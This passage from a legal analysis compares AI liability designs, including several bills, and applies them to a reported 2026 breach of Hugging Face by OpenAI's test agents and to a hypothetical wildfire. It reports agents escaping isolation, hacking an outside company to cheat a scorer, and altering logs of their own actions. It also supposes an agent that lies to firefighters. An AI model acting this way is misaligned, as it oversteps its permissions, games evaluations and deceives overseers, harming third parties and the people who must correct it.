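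Geistfeld's objection is weak when applied to catastrophes. People killed by an engineered virus didn't choose the model that helped make it, and couldn't have avoided the risk by paying more for a safer one. Health insurance doesn't compensate a family for a death, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt the insurers, so there may be little existing cover to duplicate. The ARCH Act largely avoids the objection because it applies only to catastrophes, but Aguirre's rule does not, because it covers any harm.

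Geistfeld's and Ramakrishnan's arguments are also hard to combine. Strict liability greatly increases duplicated cover only if most victims would fail to prove negligence. Ramakrishnan expects evidence of carelessness to emerge in the worst cases, and wants courts to make negligence easier to prove. If courts did so, negligence law would also create more duplicated cover.

### Product liability bills

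As Ramakrishnan points out, several of the main American tests for a product defect are close to negligence, although lawyers often call product liability strict. For example, a jury may have to weigh the risks of a design against its benefits and consider whether a safer design was feasible.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. Besides showing that the system caused harm, a claimant would have to prove a defective design, an inadequate warning, a broken express warranty, or a defective condition that made the system unreasonably dangerous. A company that deploys the system would be liable if it had substantially modified or deliberately misused the system.

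Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 uses the same four grounds and adds joint and several liability. An earlier outline of her plan also required developers to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users", a duty the Federal Trade Commission would enforce through its own rules. That wording covers a user encouraged by a chatbot to harm himself, but not a stranger whose computer an AI agent attacks.

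The Future of Life Institute's Frontier AI Products Liability Act, a model bill for the states by Tsalidis, has the most detailed rules on defects. It covers general AI models that could cause a death, a serious injury, severe psychological harm or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure if they operated without meaningful human control. Unlike Tsalidis's ARCH Act, it sets no minimum amount of harm, so one injured person could sue. The developer counts as the manufacturer and can't use the model's autonomy as a defense.

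The claimant would have to prove a defect under the state's existing law, but the court would also consider the developer's testing, its security, and whether a person could realistically have stopped the model. Suppose an AI agent controls the heating in an apartment block, and the landlord can switch it off only by phoning a helpline that closes at six. If the agent causes a gas explosion at midnight, the court could still find the agent defective despite the helpline.

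The bill would also help claimants obtain evidence. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after releasing a model. If a developer couldn't produce these records, the court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. This would help the neighbours injured in the explosion, who have no other way of knowing what the developer found in its tests.

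| | What the claimant must prove | How developers and deployers share liability |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | One of four kinds of defect, failure to warn or broken promise, and that it caused the harm | The developer is the main defendant; a deployer is liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system |
| Blackburn's draft | The same | Joint and several liability |
| Frontier AI Products Liability Act | A defect under state law, and that it caused the harm | Joint and several liability for developers, distributors and deployers, with contribution between them |

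In the explosion case, the neighbours could sue both the developer and the landlord under Tsalidis's bill. The court would divide the loss between them according to how much each caused the harm and contributed to the defect, what each knew about the risks, and how close each one's actions were to the explosion. However, the drafting is unclear because it makes each party jointly and severally liable "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause. A landlord 10% responsible could argue that it owes only 10% of the loss, which would defeat the purpose of joint and several liability.

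The developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the explosion. Routine fine-tuning wouldn't count as a substantial alteration. Like the ARCH Act, the bill would stop developers from making their customers cover these claims. Its ban applies only to companies in the model's supply chain, so it doesn't void the developer's insurance. Complying with regulation wouldn't be a defence by itself.

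Ramakrishnan notes that product liability normally applies only when a company sells or distributes a product, which excludes harm from a stolen model or one that a developer uses only in-house. Tsalidis's bill might cover in-house models, because his definition of a deployer includes companies that run a model for their own use.

People who never used a product can also lose under tests designed for its consumers. Victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued the manufacturer of the fertiliser used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim because they couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A court could similarly find that an AI model is as safe as its ordinary users expect, even if it helped someone build a weapon. Tsalidis's bill reduces this risk by directing courts to consider whether the model's safeguards could withstand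 foreseeable misuse.

### A federal bill on hacking by AI agents

In October 2026, Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The terms that MeriTalk reports require fault, although Hawley's statement that AI companies "better be on the hook for any damage that is caused" sounds like strict liability.

Under this bill, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. If the developer of the debt-collection agent had installed reasonable safeguards and the agent had still broken into the sister's bank account, the developer wouldn't be liable, though it could still have to repay her under Rhode Island's H 8052.

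Many disputes would probably concern the safeguards, because leading developers already test whether their models can hack. Ramakrishnan notes that Anthropic delayed the public release of one model because it was so good at cyberattacks, so Anthropic could hardly claim that it had no reason to know of that ability. A "reason to know" test also protects careless developers less than a test of actual knowledge, because they can't avoid liability just by refusing to investigate.

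The bill treats operators differently. Those that knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss", in MeriTalk's words, would fall under parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. The debt company knew it was running the agent, but it might not have known that the agent would break into an account. If "recklessly" refers to the company's conduct, the company would be liable only if it had ignored a serious risk. If it refers to the agent's conduct, even a careful company could be liable for what its software did, which would be much closer to strict liability. The final text should make clear whose conduct must be reckless, especially as the penalties could include prison.

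The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop an operator or developer from committing or attempting a hacking offence. That could prevent some harm that nobody could pay for, but it wouldn't help with disasters that don't involve hacking.

The bill was announced only in early October, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. In the House, Trahan's CLAIM Act was also still a proposal when the press reported it on 7 October. It aims to help third parties sue, but that doesn't establish whether they would have to prove fault. These federal bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

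## The designs compared on one real breach and one hypothetical disaster

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had ordered the attack and Hugging Face had no part in the test, so the case raises most of the problems that strict liability is meant to solve. The known damage was modest, so this section also uses a hypothetical disaster to show how the designs handle large losses.

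None of the strict liability proposals for AI was in force in the United States in July 2026, and no court has interpreted them. Applying them to the breach therefore means relying on their wording alone, which a judge might read differently.

### What matters legally about the breach

OpenAI had trained the agents and was running them. It wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents as taking "dangerous actions that no human directed". Most of the activity came from a research model the company never planned to release.

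Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly looking for information on how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident.

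Hugging Face was the main victim. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Customers seem to have lost little. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests, and some technical records of searches. The agents also used four accounts on four other services, according to the updated version of OpenAI's first public disclosure (2026).

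Cameron's *The five-day gap* describes how Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and hire outside forensic specialists. The company doesn't appear to have published the cost. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue OpenAI but asked it for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of the agents' activity, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). Because the $100 million is a request, it is weak evidence of Hugging Face's actual loss. No settlement between the companies appears to be public.

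### The lawsuits that followed

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, did sue OpenAI, filing in San Francisco on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST claims a right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. LASST wants an injunction and no damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

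LASST relies partly on California's anti-hacking law and alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in knowingly or through wilful blindness (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California's AB 316 stops OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted on their own, but LASST still has to connect the break-in to something that people at the company knew or chose not to know, which a strict liability claim would not require.

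California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and for public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court had ruled on the state's claims when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

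The state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of the 700 attacking agents as a violation, the total would be $3.5 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the disputed practices and change how it tests models, which could cost the company much more. But Hugging Face could still receive nothing, because the state mainly seeks what OpenAI gained rather than what Hugging Face spent on repairs.

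The suits may help later claimants more than they help Hugging Face. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho thinks pre-trial disclosure of evidence could produce a fuller account of what happened, although a settlement might prevent that (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

### Could Hugging Face prove negligence?

The victim of this breach would have better evidence than most victims. An internal OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents got out again the next day.

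OpenAI's decision to resume testing looks like Hugging Face's best argument. If OpenAI had waited until it understood how its agents were communicating, the agents couldn't have attacked Hugging Face that week. OpenAI answers that the people leading its response didn't understand at the time how much the agents' messages mattered, and that its controls reflected what it then knew about the threat. A jury might accept this, or might ask why a warning from late May hadn't reached those people. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* points out that the next company to have such an accident will find it harder to call it unforeseeable.

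The type of loss could be a bigger obstacle. Hugging Face mostly spent money on investigators, staff time and repairs, and negligence law often doesn't cover purely financial harm. Hugging Face could argue that the agents interfered with its servers, which are its property. Much of its evidence also exists only because OpenAI published a detailed report, and a victim would have far less evidence if the developer kept the incident quiet.

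Product liability probably wouldn't apply, because OpenAI was using its models in-house, not selling or distributing them. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing on 30 September that AI developers should pay for harm like any maker of a faulty product. Under the bill that he and Chris Murphy announced about a week later, OpenAI's liability would instead depend on whether it had put reasonable safeguards in place.

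### The strict liability designs applied to the breach

The Rhode Island bill, H 8052, fits the agents' conduct well, because a person who broke into a company's servers and copied its private code would have committed a crime. OpenAI would struggle to rebut the presumption of intent, because the agents' recorded reasoning described the attack as unauthorised. Neither absolute defence would help OpenAI, because human security testers aren't allowed to break into strangers' computers either.

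But OpenAI was the user as well as the developer. The Rhode Island bill imposes strict liability only if the conduct wasn't "a consequence of negligence" by the user. Hugging Face would therefore have to prove that OpenAI had been careful, and OpenAI would benefit from admitting carelessness. Hugging Face could then fall back on an ordinary negligence claim, but OpenAI could answer that the losses were purely financial, and it might owe nothing under either rule. A court would probably refuse to let a developer escape by blaming itself, perhaps by reading "user", which the bill doesn't define, to mean somebody else.

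New York's bill has a similar flaw. It would release OpenAI from strict liability if OpenAI, as the user, could reasonably have anticipated what the agents did, so California's claim that the attack was foreseeable would help OpenAI avoid that liability.

Aguirre's rule would probably make OpenAI pay without these complications. The agents worked for days without human direction, which easily satisfies his test for autonomy. They also found security flaws that nobody had reported before, so they were probably at expert level in their strongest skills. They seem likely to count as general too, since the models involved were large language models. OpenAI could resist only if the rule were limited to "full" AGI. The rule covers any harm, so Hugging Face could recover the cost of its investigators and staff time. Executives would be personally liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct,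 which would be hard to prove against leaders who hadn't understood the early warnings.

The ARCH Act almost certainly wouldn't apply. Nobody died or suffered physical injury, and even the $100 million that Delangue requested is a tenth of the Act's threshold for property damage. The infrastructure threshold has no number, so Hugging Face could argue that it qualifies because software developers everywhere depend on its platform. But the Act requires a significant disruption, and the agents mostly read and copied data. Hugging Face found that no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected.

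OpenAI might also have argued that the Act doesn't cover a model it never released, because the Act declares "development, training, and release" abnormally dangerous. That argument would probably fail, since Tsalidis's liability clause covers harm from any frontier model and doesn't mention release.

The European Parliament's 2020 draft would have applied only if the harm occurred in the EU and the agent was on the list of high-risk systems. Hugging Face could then have recovered up to €1 million. Under Illinois SB 3444, OpenAI could still have faced a negligence claim, because the breach was too small for the bill's liability protection to apply.

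Under Trout's design, the breach would count as a Critical AI Occurrence if it "easily could have" caused catastrophic losses. OpenAI's insurer would then pay Hugging Face no matter how careful OpenAI had been. Judging by the nuclear precedent, an official might decide that the breach didn't qualify, since even the accident at Three Mile Island didn't count as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence.

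### What Weil's formula would make of it

Under Weil's scheme, punitive damages depend on how large a catastrophe OpenAI was risking when it ran the tests. Suppose a jury puts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at one in 100,000, which is an expected loss of $100 million. Suppose also that a break-in like this one had a 20% chance of happening and cost Hugging Face $5 million, which makes the expected payable harm $1 million. The expected loss from the disaster is 100 times that, so the punitive damages would be 100 times Hugging Face's loss, or $500 million. If the jury thought the disaster a hundred times less likely, the punitive damages would be $5 million. These numbers are invented, and the real evidence would not narrow them down much.

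Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their sample showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the evaluated records contained successful alterations, all small. A claimant would say that agents willing to falsify records might one day hide something far worse. OpenAI would reply that, in the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. That makes the breach resemble Weil's clinical trial, in which the agent also had a narrow goal.

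The breach also offers some evidence on whether near misses will be common enough for his scheme to work. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which suggests that warnings can be frequent. But IBTimes UK notes that these weren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. And if an incident injures nobody, there is no plaintiff to win punitive damages.

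### A wildfire that kills 150 people

Suppose a small firm owns a solar farm in dry hills and the power line that connects it to the grid. The firm builds an agent on a frontier developer's model to run the line. During a storm, the agent keeps the power on to meet a sales target and tells the fire service that the line is dead. The line falls and starts a wildfire that kills 150 people. The losses are $1.5 billion for the deaths, valued at $10 million each, and $1.5 billion for destroyed property.

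The firm has $20 million, including its insurance, while the developer can pay the whole $3 billion. The developer had published a safety plan and followed it, and an outside auditor had given its model a clean report six months earlier.

The table shows how much of the loss the victims would have to bear. It assumes that when both companies are liable, the victims can collect everything from either one, and that a euro is worth a dollar.

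| Design | Neither company was careless | Only the firm was careless | Both were careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $3 billion | $2.98 billion | nothing |
| Illinois SB 3444 | $3 billion | $2.98 billion | $2.98 billion |
| European Parliament's 2020 draft | $2.997 billion | $2.997 billion | $2.997 billion |
| Rhode Island H 8052 | nothing | $2.98 billion | nothing |
| Aguirre's rule, without a safe harbour | nothing | nothing | nothing |
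| ARCH Act | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Weil's scheme | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Trout's design | nothing | nothing | nothing |

**Negligence and SB 3444.** Under ordinary negligence, the developer could use the clean audit as evidence that it took care, and the victims could offer evidence that it didn't. If they won against both companies, the firm would pay $20 million and the developer the other $2.98 billion. In a state where each company owes only its own share, a developer found 40% responsible would pay $1.2 billion, and the victims would go without $1.78 billion. SB 3444 would protect a developer that was careless but not reckless, because a person who lied to the fire service in this way would probably have committed a crime. The audit would not affect that protection, which depends on the published plan and report.

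Under the 2020 draft, if the agent was on the list, the bereaved families would share €2 million, about €13,300 for each death, and the property owners would share €1 million. The firm or its insurer could easily pay that. Under the EU's current product rules, people who proved that the model was defective could recover far more from the developer, but businesses that lost buildings could not.

Under **H 8052**, the developer would owe the full $3 billion if the firm had been careful, because a human operator who behaved like the agent would be at least negligent. If the firm had been careless, the developer would not be strictly liable, as in the debt-collection example, and the victims could recover only the firm's $20 million unless they proved that the developer was careless too. New York's bill could leave them with nothing even if the firm had been careful, provided the firm could have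 anticipated what the agent might do.

Under **Aguirre's rule**, the developer would pay at least $2.98 billion. The firm would pay the rest if it counted as a provider, but it might count as an end user because it ran the agent only for itself. The audit could matter more here than under any other strict rule, because the developer would be liable only for ordinary negligence if an accredited auditor had approved a full safety case. A general report that found no serious faults wouldn't be enough.

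**The ARCH Act.** The fire exceeds the thresholds for both deaths and property damage, so the developer would owe $3 billion whatever the audit found. It could then try to recover the firm's $20 million under the state's general law on shared liability. The attorney general could also seek a civil penalty of up to $5 million.

**Under Weil's scheme**, the developer would owe the $3 billion plus punitive damages if a court treated its part as abnormally dangerous. Suppose the model had a 1% chance of causing such a fire and again carried $100 million of expected uninsurable harm. The expected payable harm would be $30 million, and the punitive damages would be $10 billion. That is just over three times the compensation, so the award would meet the Supreme Court's rough single-digit limit on the ratio, unlike the one in Weil's clinical trial example. The Court's rule against punishing a company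 for harm to people outside the lawsuit would still be a problem.

**Trout's design.** The developer's insurer would pay the $3 billion and the firm would owe nothing, even if it had been careless. If five frontier developers copied the American nuclear system, the responsible developer's insurer would pay the first $500 million. All five developers would then contribute $500 million each, including the four that had nothing to do with the fire.

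Under Ramakrishnan's reforms, a jury could infer from the agent's lie alone that the developer was careless, or the developer might have to prove that it was careful. The audit would be the developer's best evidence. If the jury accepted it, the victims could recover only from the firm.

The results in this example depend heavily on the developer's wealth. If the developer could pay only $1 billion, both Aguirre's rule and the ARCH Act would leave the victims about $2 billion short. Under Weil's and Trout's designs, the victims could still recover in full if insurers had sold the developer enough cover, which is plausible for a $3 billion loss but not yet for one of $200 billion.

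### The designs side by side

| Design | Trigger | Liable party | Defences | Sharing rule | Cap | Insurance | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Harm from a system strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Whoever creates, provides or hosts it | Safe harbours that restore fault-based liability | Joint and several | None | Not compulsory | Relies on personal and criminal liability for executives |
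| European Parliament, 2020 | Harm from a listed high-risk system | Operators | Force majeure | Joint and several, then by degree of control | €2 million for death or injury, €1 million for other harm | Compulsory | No provision |
| Rhode Island and New York bills | Conduct that would be a tort or crime if a person did it | Developers | Human standard of care; capabilities failure; the user's or intermediary's fault (Rhode Island) or foresight (New York) | General state law | None | Not compulsory | General state law |
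| ARCH Act | 100 deaths, 500 injuries, over $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of infrastructure | Frontier developers | No defence of compliance or autonomy | Joint and several, with contribution | None | Not compulsory | General state law |
| Weil | Harm from abnormally dangerous AI development | Every company whose part was abnormally dangerous | No compliance defence | Joint and several in many states | None | Compulsory, rising with the danger | Yes, without malice or recklessness |
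| US nuclear law | Nuclear accident, with strict liability if the regulator declares it extraordinary | Operator's cover pays for everyone liable | Waived after an extraordinary accident | All owners of large reactors contribute | About $16.3 billion | Compulsory | Restricted |
| Trout | Critical AI Occurrence | Developer alone | The claimant's own wrongdoing or failure to limit losses | None, because liability is exclusive | Set by lawmakers, perhaps $200 billion | Compulsory, with a state programme above it | Relies on fees for the largest risks |
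| Illinois SB 3444 | Critical harm, which activates a shield | Anyone else who was at fault | Published plan and report, unless the developer acted intentionally or recklessly | General state law | None | Not compulsory | General state law |
| Ramakrishnan | Carelessness, which a jury may infer from plain misbehaviour | Whoever was careless | Reasonable care | General state law | None | Not compulsory | General state law |

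### Where the designs agree and where they conflict

Under all these designs, someone must show which AI system caused the harm. Hugging Face knew by 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public didn't learn whose agent it was until OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July. Strict liability wouldn't have shortened that wait. If the agent had run on a published model on somebody's private computers, Hugging Face might never have found anyone to claim against.

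The designs also make a person or company pay, never the software. Tsalidis explicitly provides that an AI model can't own property, make contracts or be a party to a lawsuit. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told the October panel that Keith reported on, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." SB 3444 differs from the other designs because an agent's autonomous conduct can help its developer qualify for the shield.

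Some parts of these designs are easy to combine. A legislature could add compulsory insurance to Aguirre's rule or to the ARCH Act, and victims would then receive compensation more reliably under either. It could also use the ARCH Act for disasters and a conduct test like Rhode Island's for smaller accidents, if it dropped Rhode Island's absolute defences. If H 8052 kept those defences and Rhode Island passed it after the ARCH Act, a developer whose system had behaved as well as a careful human could argue that the newer law cancelled its liability for a catastrophe.

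Exclusive and joint liability can't both apply to the same accident, because joint liability would let the wildfire's victims sue the firm and exclusive liability wouldn't. Economic channelling, as in American nuclear law, comes closest to a compromise, because the victims could sue anyone at fault and the developer's insurance would pay. But the firm would still have little financial reason to act on warnings, unless the insurer could recover some of the money from the firm.

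A cap also conflicts with Weil's punitive damages. If the law limits a developer's liability to $200 billion, a court can't award $800 billion after a near miss, and the developer's incentive to avoid larger disasters has to come from fees or regulation. The ARCH Act and SB 3444 conflict even more directly, because at 100 deaths the ARCH Act gives victims a new claim and SB 3444 can take away the claim they had.
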